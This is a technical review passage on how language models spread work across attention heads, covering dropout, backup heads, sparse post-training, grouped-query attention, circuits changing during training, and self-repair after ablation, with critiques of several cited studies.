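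Suppose $k$ such heads share a total write of $s$ logits equally and lose their writes independently. Each contributes $s/\big(k(1-p)\big)$ with probability $1-p$ and nothing otherwise. The variance of their sum is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{s^2\, p}{(1-p)\,k} .$$

For $s = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 1.0 logit with one head and 0.5 with four. If the model chooses between two names and these heads supply the whole logit difference, the loss without dropout would be 0.049 nats. The table adds the weight penalties from the example above.

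| Heads sharing the write | Weight cost $C(k)$ | Standard deviation (logits) | Chance of losing the whole write | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.101 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.71 | 1% | 0.066 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.056 |

Dropout adds 0.052 nats to the loss with one head but only 0.007 with four. Most of the one-head increase comes from the one case in ten where the model has to guess.

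The balance between the two pressures depends on how often the model needs the function. The weight penalty applies throughout training, while dropout does damage only on tokens that use the function. A second head reduces the loss by 0.034 nats on each of those tokens, but if only one token in a hundred uses the function, the reduction averages 0.0003 nats per token. Common functions should therefore spread over more heads than rare ones. Neither calculation depends on the number of heads in the model.

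Many transformers apply dropout to an attention layer's output after adding up the heads. This zeroes entries of the sum regardless of how many heads wrote to them, so sharing a contribution among several heads gives no advantage.

Removing whole heads during training seems to change what spare heads learn. *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2020) tried this in speech recognition models and reported consistently better accuracy. Heads that had been redundant under ordinary training learned useful patterns. This fits the idea that whether spare heads do anything depends on the training procedure as well as the model's size. But the result comes from speech models, and a head with a useful attention pattern may still contribute little to the output.

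### Backup heads with and without dropout

GPT-2 small has Backup Name Movers, heads that copy names mainly when the regular Name Movers fail. Wang and colleagues suggested early on that these heads exist because dropout trained the model to cope with parts that don't work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head, 10.6, adds 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the main Name Movers are removed.

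The variance calculation describes heads that all contribute when the model runs normally, so it doesn't directly predict a head like 10.6, which contributes little until others fail. But dropout could also favor such a head, because a head in a later layer can steady the output by filling in only when an earlier head's write is missing. Head 10.6 could do this for the Name Movers in layer 9, but not for head 10.0, which is in the same layer as 10.6.

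If dropout were the whole explanation, models trained without it should have no backup heads. Informal evidence from GPT-Neo, an open family that includes a model about the size of GPT-2 small, suggests otherwise. In the discussion under *a walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, one commenter recalled that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout. A reply relayed a remark by Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's coauthors, that GPT-Neo does seem to have some backup heads.

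Another comment in the thread describes testing GPT-Neo on ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 showed an induction pattern. Ablating head 6.1 raised the loss, while ablating 6.0, 6.6 or 6.11 lowered it. With 6.1 already ablated, however, ablating the other three raised the loss. The commenter concluded that compensation still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

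This is weak evidence for a comparison of degree because it comes from one kind of artificial input. It also doesn't show that the three heads changed what they wrote. They may write the same vectors with or without head 6.1, and later layers may make better use of those vectors when it is missing. The commenter's guess is close to this.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any dropout, which is firmer evidence that dropout isn't necessary for it. They conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break components during training, which would act as a "natural dropout" and favor robustness. Dropout could still make backup heads stronger or more common in models trained with it.

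McDougall and colleagues note that the Pythia models were trained without dropout, so a difference between GPT-2 small and a Pythia model of similar size could come from dropout instead of capacity. They found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout because Pythia also uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

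Backup heads in models without dropout refute the idea that training keeps no spare heads only if those heads have nothing else to do. A head that copies names or repeated words in other contexts lowers the loss there, and its ability to stand in for a Name Mover may be a side effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review that covers studies of head removal, takes the opposite view that redundancy is functional, because it lets a model keep working when some of its heads fail. This helps anyone who prunes the model, but it can explain why the redundancy developed only if similar failures happened during training.

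### Making attention sparse after training

GPT-2 small can perform some tasks with far fewer heads if further training rewards it for using fewer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate that is either open or closed to each attention weight in trained models. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and key at its two positions. A closed gate stops the head from moving anything between those positions, so a head with all its gates closed writes nothing.

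They then trained the models to minimise the expected number of open gates, on condition that the loss stayed below a set target:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau ,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. The training procedure adjusts the balance automatically. While the loss is below $\tau$, the pressure to close gates grows, and when the loss rises above $\tau$, the pressure eases.

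| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss $\tau$ (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences (tokens) | 64 | 512 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, so the loss rose slightly, which increased perplexity by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo. In GPT-2, each head has far fewer than one open link per position on average.

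Draye and colleagues then counted the heads needed to explain a behavior. They ranked the heads by how much resample ablation of each one changed the logit difference. Keeping the top heads active and freezing the rest, they looked for the smallest set that preserved 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that required continuing a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the sparse version needed 9. Across IOI and three other tests on the two models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

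The ranking includes heads that act only through later heads, so these are not counts of direct contributions. The 61 may also include heads that have little to do with copying, because freezing many small outputs at once can disturb the rest of the network. In the sparse model, most of the frozen heads may already have been writing almost nothing.

Another analysis by Draye and colleagues comes closer to measuring direct contribution. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how internal features associated with "large" influenced the logit of "small", holding the network's nonlinear parts fixed. In the sparse GPT-2, five heads in the late layers carried 80 per cent of this influence, reading from the position of "large" and writing directly to the last position. The original model needed more than forty heads for the same share. Across ten such analyses, the sparse model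 needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the influence between two features.

Concentrating GPT-2 small's functions in fewer heads raised the loss by only 0.02 nats, with the same 144 heads available before and after. The earlier spread was therefore not needed to reach roughly this loss. If a shortage of heads had forced the model to spread its functions, the loss should have risen much more. An average can hide larger losses on rare functions, since a rise of 2 nats on one token in a hundred would also average 0.02. But the tested behaviors survived with fewer heads, and OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks.

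Making GPT-2 sparse did more than remove its surplus heads. Further training reorganised the computation, and the gates gave heads a way to write nothing, which ordinary softmax attention lacks. On IOI and on a task where the model has to name a later year, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in the original and sparse versions. The experiment shows that a more concentrated solution exists close to the original one, but not that the original model could have lost its extra heads without retraining.

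The experiment also doesn't show that scarcity caused the original spread of work across heads. Ordinary training has no term that rewards using fewer heads, so the work may have stayed spread out because the loss was almost the same either way. Draye and colleagues found similarly diffuse attention in a four-layer toy model that adds two-digit numbers, but each layer had only one head, so the attention was spread across tokens rather than the work across heads. When trained with a penalty on attention links, the model still gave correct sums, but it attended first to the digits to be added and then to the carry only when there was one.

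If the simplest form of the argument about spare heads were right, a few heads would dominate. But in the original GPT-2, too, copying a string of letters involved dozens of heads, even allowing for some that may have been counted by accident. The work became concentrated in fewer heads only when Draye and colleagues trained the model further, after ordinary training, with a penalty for spreading it out. They leave open whether a model trained with the penalty from the start would end up with different circuits.

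## The view that architecture and training history set the pattern

Language models of the same size can differ widely in which heads a task depends on and in how much removing a few of them hurts performance. A shortage of heads, or the lack of any reward for spare ones, should affect these models similarly. The pattern may therefore depend on choices that have little to do with size, such as whether heads share weights and what text the model learns from, or on chance events during training.

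### Three models of about a billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters on every token, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters in total. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and the other two were trained on DCLM. For each task, Xu chose small sets of heads based on where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu did the same to random heads in the same layers.

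On IOI, all three models gave the correct name the higher logit on at least 99.6 per cent of prompts, and their mean logit differences were between 3.64 and 4.00. But they depended on different heads. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised accuracy in the other two models. OLMo's largest drop, 32 points, came from removing its S-Inhibition heads, and OLMoE's largest, 18 points, came from removing the heads that attend to the correct name. Removing the heads that attend to the correct name from Pythia raised its accuracy by 7 points.

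In another task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. All three models were right 99.6 per cent of the time. Removing the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. Judged by accuracy, the task looks concentrated in a few heads in Pythia and spread out in the other two models. The logits show less contrast, because the same removal cut OLMo's logit difference of 5.0 by 2.0 and OLMoE's of 4.8 by 2.3. The five heads therefore accounted for at least 40 per cent of the logit difference in both models, but what remained was usually enough for the right answer.

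These are total effects, and Xu tested only heads with the expected attention patterns. Some detail of the prompts may also matter, because GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on only 57 per cent of Xu's IOI prompts, far less often than in Wang and colleagues' study.

Models of equal size may also differ in how many heads they actively use. Xu cites a companion study in which 43 to 78 per cent of heads in models of this size mainly attended to the first token. The share was higher in models trained on DCLM than in those trained on the Pile, and lower in the mixture-of-experts model. Counting every head can therefore overstate how many the model has available, as with the collapsed heads in BLOOM.

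Some kinds of head do recur across architectures. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that move one step along a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. But models may differ in how much they depend on particular heads for such sequences. Removing Xu's top five candidates lowered OLMo's score by 81 points but OLMoE's by only 2. OLMo's drop is weak evidence that those five heads in particular matter, because they were all in layer 0, where removing five random heads lowered the score by 58 points on average.

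### Query heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own query matrix, but each group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix, together called a KV head. With $h$ query heads and $n$ KV heads, each KV head serves $r = h/n$ query heads. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing them makes this store $r$ times smaller.

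Query heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, because their queries differ. They also keep separate blocks of the output matrix. The OV half of head $i$ in group $g$ is

$$W_{OV}^{i} = W_O^{i}\, W_V^{g},$$

so each query head still has its own direct contribution, and DLA works as before. Sharing restricts what a group can read from a token, since all its heads receive the same value vector.

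That restriction doesn't mean that one head will do most of the writing. The weight-decay calculation for standard heads, extended to a group, suggests the opposite. Splitting a write among standard heads raised only the cost of attending. In a group, the penalty counts the shared key and value matrices only once. If $k$ heads in one group attend to the same token and split a write equally, the smallest penalty is

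$$C_{\text{group}}(k) = \frac{\|W_{OV}\|_*}{\sqrt{k}} + \sqrt{k}\,\|W_{QK}\|_* ,$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the whole write and $W_{QK}$ is the attention product that each head needs. With the same norms as before, 10 and 6, the costs are:

| Heads sharing the write | Standard attention | One group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 22 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 34 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 46 | 18.8 |

The weight-decay penalty is slightly lower for two heads in a group than for one, but much higher for two standard heads than for one. Weight decay should therefore do less to concentrate the direct contribution in one head under grouped-query attention, at least within a group. As before, the calculation is only a rough guide to models trained with AdamW.

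### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention concentrates a model's work in fewer heads than standard attention does. He compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table gives the number of ablations that destroyed 80 per cent of each model's performance.

| Model | Query heads | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
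|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer ablations than Pythia-1.4B on every task, although it is five times as large. At face value, the results suggest that architecture explains the difference better than size does.

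But an ablation silences only one head in Pythia, whereas in Qwen2.5, according to Venkatesh's appendix, it silences a KV head and all the query heads in its group, which number six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. Counted in query heads, the IOI results for Qwen2.5 become 7, 6 and 7, higher than Pythia's 5, 2 and 3. One query head in the group may still account for the whole effect, but the experiment can't separate it from the rest. The five top-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.6 to 0.10, all belong to one group, as one would expect if every head received its group's score. If the induction ablations worked the same way, six of them in Qwen2.5-7B silenced between 7 and 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

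Another problem is that the top heads for both IOI and factual recall are in layer 0 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Ablating such a head can disrupt the whole model even if the head writes almost nothing directly to the logits. As a control for IOI, Venkatesh ablated a random head in the middle of the network, which did no damage. This control isn't enough, because Xu found that removing random layer-0 heads can be very destructive. The other KV heads in layer 0 would make a better control. Venkatesh also found the same top heads on easy and hard facts and takes this as evidence of a stable circuit, but general damage to the model's input processing would produce the same result.

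Qwen2.5-0.5B offers better evidence on IOI. Its top heads are in the last layer, followed only by one MLP layer and the final normalisation, so much of their effect is probably direct. Silencing one group of heads in that layer changed the logit difference from 0.39 to −0.15. This suggests that at most seven of the model's 336 query heads supply most of its preference for the correct name.

The paper's account of factual recall is inconsistent. The text gives eight ablations for Qwen2.5-0.5B but the table gives one, and the claim of a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends partly on the figure of eight. The text also attributes accuracy losses of 97.2 and 92.8 per cent in the larger models to a single KV head, but the table lists them as the result of ablating every head in layer 0.

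The Pythia results are also open to doubt. Venkatesh measured IOI logit differences of 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55, from the smallest model to the largest. Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B, and the figures in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* imply about 4.4 in Pythia-410M. Model size can't explain the gap, because both models fall within the range of sizes Venkatesh tested. Differences in the prompts or the scoring probably do. A low baseline also makes each head look more important. The top head in Pythia-6.9B accounts for 0.25 logits, which is 46 per cent of Venkatesh's baseline but would be 6 per cent of a baseline of 4.

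Venkatesh scored the heads for IOI on only 20 sentences. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top head's effect came out at 0.77 logits, but a separate check of the same ablation implies 0.54. Errors that large would scramble the ranking of Pythia's heads, which have smaller effects, and ablating heads in the wrong order inflates the count.

Pythia-160M did 7.7 nats worse than chance on the induction sequences, so it had no performance to lose, and its entry of "over 20" doesn't indicate a spread-out circuit. Its 135 for factual recall is also odd, because it means the model kept more than a fifth of its accuracy after losing 134 of its 144 heads. In Pythia-6.9B, the count went from 4 to 93 when Venkatesh switched to a different set of facts, a larger change than most of the differences between models.

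Even without these problems, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts also differed in the factual recall test, where Pythia completed statements and Qwen2.5 answered questions. A few heads can dominate the direct contribution under standard attention too. Excluding copy-suppression heads, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* counts only one head in Pythia-410M and two in Pythia-12B that contribute at least 0.5 logits on IOI.

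### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a study of number comparison, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) also found a difference between model families, but grouped-query attention does not explain it well. They gave six models prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and all six chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" at least 98 per cent of the time. To find the heads responsible, they ran each model on a prompt with the two numbers swapped, inserted one head's output from the original prompt, and measured what fraction of the original logit difference this restored.

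They conclude that the Qwen models rely on one or two heads that write a "greater than" signal, while Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B spread that signal across many components. Their published scores only partly support this. The last column of the table below shows the top head's share of the ten largest scores.

| Model | Top head | Second head | Top head's share of ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 43% |
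| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 16% |

Gemma's scores are indeed low and even. In Llama, though, the top head stands out more than in three of the four Qwen models.

The stronger evidence for a difference between the models is where the signal first appears. Bhardia and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped just before the layer with the top heads and separated just after it. In Llama and Gemma, they had begun to separate before the top head's layer, so this head seems to pass on an existing signal. The signal could also be present earlier in the Qwen models, in a direction with too little variance to be among the top two.

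Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, but their direct contribution to the logits is not concentrated in one or two heads, as it is in Qwen. Sharing keys and values is therefore not enough to produce that concentration. The difference between the families must come from something else, such as training data, other features of the architecture or the instruction tuning of the Llama and Gemma models.

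It is still unclear how the families compare in direct contribution. Bhardia and colleagues traced direct effects on the output only in the Qwen models, because they found no clear set of heads to trace in the other two families. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top heads act partly through later neurons. Head 24.5 is the main input to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 is the main input to one in layer 31 that promotes "No". DLA would attribute this part of the effect to the MLP layers.

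### A circuit that moves during training

Comparing model families changes many things at once, but following one model through training keeps its architecture and size fixed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject-verb agreement, using one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The model has to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", so a head has to carry the subject's grammatical number to the last position.

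They tested each head in two ways. Mean ablation showed how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared without the head. Inserting its output from the sentence with the opposite number showed how far the preference moved towards the wrong verb. The head's score is the lower of the two results. In Pythia-1B, three heads mattered most:

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
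|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 48% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Two heads in the last layer carried grammatical number early in training, and by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had taken over this role. The model's behavior changed little. It was right on 99.0 per cent of sentence pairs at step 2,000 and 94.8 per cent at the end, and its average preference for the right verb rose slightly.

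The number of MLP neurons needed at the subject's position to reach a score of 50 per cent fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to about 31 at the end of training. Many of these neurons first sent their signal through head 15.7 and later through head 13.7.

The change of heads probably also altered the direct contributions. In Pythia, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so the output of a last-layer head passes through only the final normalisation before the unembedding. The effects of heads 15.7 and 15.2 are therefore almost entirely direct. Head 13.7 also acts through neurons in layers 14 and 15, so DLA would probably understate its importance. During such a change, a rank-1 share could fall even as the model came to depend more on a single head.

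The ten runs of Pythia-410M ended with very different patterns. In four of them, the leading head at step 2,000 was still the leader at the end. The set of the top three heads changed in every run. At the end of training, the leader's score ranged from 32 to 88 per cent, so the final 67 per cent in Pythia-1B is well within the range for the smaller model. The study has only one run at the larger size, so it can't show whether size makes a difference.

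The leading head's score fell between step 2,000 and the end of training in eight of the ten runs, and the average fell from 69 to 58 per cent. The number of neurons needed fell in every run, so the work can become less concentrated among heads while becoming more concentrated among neurons.

Capacity alone can't explain why the pattern changed, because the number of heads and all the widths stayed the same. Heads might still become scarcer during a run as the model learns new functions, which could account for a change within that run. But it doesn't explain the spread among the ten finished models, which have the same capacity and had the same amount of training. A score of 32 or 88 per cent in one model therefore doesn't measure how much capacity the model has.

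In every run of the 24-layer models, the final leading head was in layers 16 to 23, and only a few heads mattered. Architecture, size or the task may still determine roughly how many heads contribute and how deep they are, while the course of training determines which heads they are and how much each contributes.

### Training runs that would isolate the architecture

One could test the effect of grouped-query attention by training several models with the same tokenizer, data, data order, optimiser and number of training steps, varying only how many query heads share a KV head, for example one, two, four or eight. A steady trend across group sizes would be much stronger evidence than a single comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5.

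The number of parameters makes an exact match difficult. With residual width $D$, standard attention has $4D^2$ weights per layer, while grouped-query attention has

$$2D^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

For groups of six, this is $2.33D^2$ weights, or 42 per cent fewer. An experimenter could leave the model smaller or add the same number of weights to the MLP layers. A wider MLP might change how the heads share their work, as it did in Smithline and Mascioli's addition models, so the experiment should include both versions.

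Each version also needs several random seeds. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, note that researchers rarely test whether circuits are stable across instances of the same architecture. The final scores in Yao and colleagues' ten runs have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If other tasks vary as much, it would take about seven runs of each architecture for a 20-point difference between them to be twice its standard error, and about 27 runs of each for a 10-point difference. A separate set of runs could keep the architecture fixed and change the training data.

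Researchers should test all the models with the same prompts and the same kind of ablation. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different choices of altered prompt can lead to different circuits for the same task. The main measurements should be each query head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating that head without the rest of its group. Researchers could already make both measurements in the Qwen2.5 models, which would show whether the single ablations that Venkatesh reports correspond to one dominant head or to a group of six or seven.

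## What happens when the dominant heads are removed

If a few heads dominate because no others can perform the same function, removing them should lower the answer's logit by at least their full direct contribution. In most experiments, the drop is smaller. Other heads sometimes compensate, but part of the difference comes from changes that don't involve backup heads, so a small drop is not enough to show that a model has duplicate heads.

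*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel et al., 2019), an early pruning study, showed that removing individual heads from a transformer need not hurt performance much. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be part of the reason. But a model can also tolerate losing a head because that head did very little. A better test is to remove heads known to contribute a lot and look for changes elsewhere in the model.

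### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered replacement heads while checking their IOI circuit for gaps. Each class in the circuit has several heads, so they suspected they had missed some Name Movers. They replaced the outputs of the three Name Movers they had found with averages, expecting the model to fail at the task. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although these heads have the largest positive direct effects in the model. They then repeated their path-patching search in the damaged model and gave the name Backup Name Movers to the eight heads with the strongest direct influence.

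In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resemble Name Movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and the last seems to copy the subject of a clause, which here is also "John". The last two would normally favor the wrong name, so they are not duplicates of a Name Mover.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal with zero ablation and measured the backups' direct contributions before and after:

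| | Intact model | Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |

The logit difference fell by 11 per cent, about twice the drop that Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different ablations and prompts. The backup heads together gained 1.11 logits, four times the drop in the logit difference. They also responded more strongly as more of the three Name Movers were removed.

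The backups' gain was a response to losing the Name Movers in particular, rather than to damage in general. To test this, the study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in how much their removal harmed the task and in how far it shifted the output. For each set, it ranked the remaining heads by how much more their own ablation mattered once the set was gone. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time after removal of the Name Movers, but only 40 per cent of the time after removal of the matched sets, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

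The backup heads' response also helps to preserve the answer. When the experimenters removed the Name Movers but held the eight backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. This is only about half of the backups' gain in direct contribution. Other components probably respond in turn, since copy-suppression heads have less to suppress when the backups write less of the correct name.

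Wang and colleagues' list of eight heads is also incomplete. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs caused a loss of 0.90 logits, but only four of those heads are on the list. Doing the same with eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27 logits, with wide variation.

Removing the Name Movers and the documented backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. Components that can substitute for each other should behave like this, because when only one group is removed, the other compensates for the loss.

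### Removing a whole attention layer

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in their 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 incomplete factual statements as prompts. On each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction. They then ablated one attention layer by replacing its output at the last position, and recorded the contributions again. A layer can influence only the layers after it, so any change in a later layer's contribution is a response to the ablation.

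In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They describe it with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ normally equals $u$:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u, \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

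Normally, $f$ adds nothing and the output is $u$. Setting $x$ to zero makes $f$ supply $u$, so the output stays the same. Removing $x$ also leaves the output unchanged in the other toy model, where $f$ always cancels $x$, but that model has no spare component.

In the real model, late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the top prediction, but they lowered it less when an earlier attention layer was no longer raising it. At middle layers, this change and the Hydra effect together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

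The share of the 70 per cent that came from replacement depends on the depth of the ablation. Later attention layers contributed more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation followed the size of the loss most closely, almost all of it came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, rather than from replacement heads.

Ablating a whole layer also limits what the experiment can show about individual heads. It removes each head together with any heads in the same layer that might have replaced it, and it doesn't show which heads in layer 20 responded. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether layer 20 restored only the logit or also the information that later layers would have used from layer 18.

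### Removing one head on ordinary text

Both of these experiments used prompts of a single kind. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on ordinary text and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta c_h ,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta c_h$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text brings this to about zero. If the correct logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The other 0.3 logits have come from somewhere else in the model.

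They applied this to every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the text the model was trained on. Removing any one of many heads in the later layers lowered the logit by less than that head's direct contribution. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, although in Pythia no attention or MLP layer comes after them.

Averages over all tokens are hard to interpret because each head's direct contribution is large on only a few of them. Rushing and Nanda therefore also measured self-repair on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head contributed most. They found self-repair in the later layers of several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was incomplete on average, so most removals still made the model's predictions worse.

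Heads 20.6 and 22.11 in Pythia-410M show self-repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranges from almost none to more than the head's whole contribution. Where it exceeds the contribution, the correct token's logit is higher without the head than with it. On other tokens, self-repair is negative even though the head was helping, because later components contributed less to that logit without it. For head 20.14, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relation between the head's contribution on a token and how much its removal lowered the logit. They conclude that no simple rule, such as later layers restoring 70 per cent of the lost contribution, fits the data.

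### When suppression and erasure stop

On the IOI task, part of the repair comes from the copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that without the Name Movers' signal, these heads attend about equally to both names. They then no longer lower "Mary" much relative to "John", which restores part of the lost logit difference without any component writing more in favor of "Mary".

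*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured this release separately from the other responses in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It removed the ten heads that contributed most to the answer among those that attend to the relevant names. The rest of the model made good 0.97 logits:

| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Net increase from all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Release of copy suppression | 0.32 |
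| Final normalisation (the remainder) | 0.14 |

In the intact model, the suppression heads lowered the answer's logit by 0.41, and the removal reduced this suppression by about four fifths. This source of repair soon runs out, because once the heads stop suppressing the answer, there is no suppression left to reduce. With twenty or more heads removed, the net increase from other components was at least twice the gain from reduced suppression.

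The balance was different in the much smaller Pythia-410M. There, the study removed heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.80 logits and found that the logit difference went up slightly. It then repeated the removal while holding some of the later heads at their normal outputs:

| Later heads held at their normal outputs | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | +0.07 |
| The main backup heads | −0.08 |
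| The main backup heads and two copy-suppression heads | −0.73 |

When neither group could respond, the removal cost 91 per cent of the heads' direct contribution, close to what one would expect if nothing else could do their job. Most of the protection depended on the two suppression heads. Holding them first and the backups second might divide the credit differently, since each group can react to the other. (The balance shifts again in larger Pythia models.)

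MLP neurons can produce the same effect. Suppose a head directly raises a token's logit by 1.0, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by lowering the logit by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under the definition, the other 0.7 counts as self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found many neurons in the last MLP layer that help repair the loss of an ablated head by lowering the correct logit less than before. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where this layer repaired the most. The neuron that contributed most to the repair was usually one of this kind. The layer as a whole was mostly raising the correct logit, so its total contribution would have hidden the effect.

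Often a few neurons account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct contribution on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. The most important neurons vary from token to token, and in the Pythia-160M experiment no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

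### Repair by the final normalisation

The repair of heads in Pythia's last layer must come from the final normalisation. Subtracting $\Delta c_h$ from the formula for removing such a head leaves

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta c_h\right),$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are again the normalisation scales before and after the removal. If the scale shrinks, every remaining contribution grows.

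The scale usually shrinks because a head that strongly favors the correct token tends to write in a direction that other components also write in. Removing its output shortens the residual stream, and a replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way and restore the length. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the scale, mean ablation did so on 99 per cent of them, and resample ablation on 91 per cent.

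A smaller scale also stretches the gaps between logits, so the model becomes more confident in whatever the remaining components already favored.

For each token, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to normalisation by the removed head's direct contribution and limited the result to between 0 and 100 per cent. The average was around 30 per cent in many layers. They suggest that normalisation accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair, but their calculation gives a share of the head's contribution rather than of the total repair. If normalisation restored 30 per cent of a head's contribution and total repair came to 60 per cent, normalisation would supply half of the repair.

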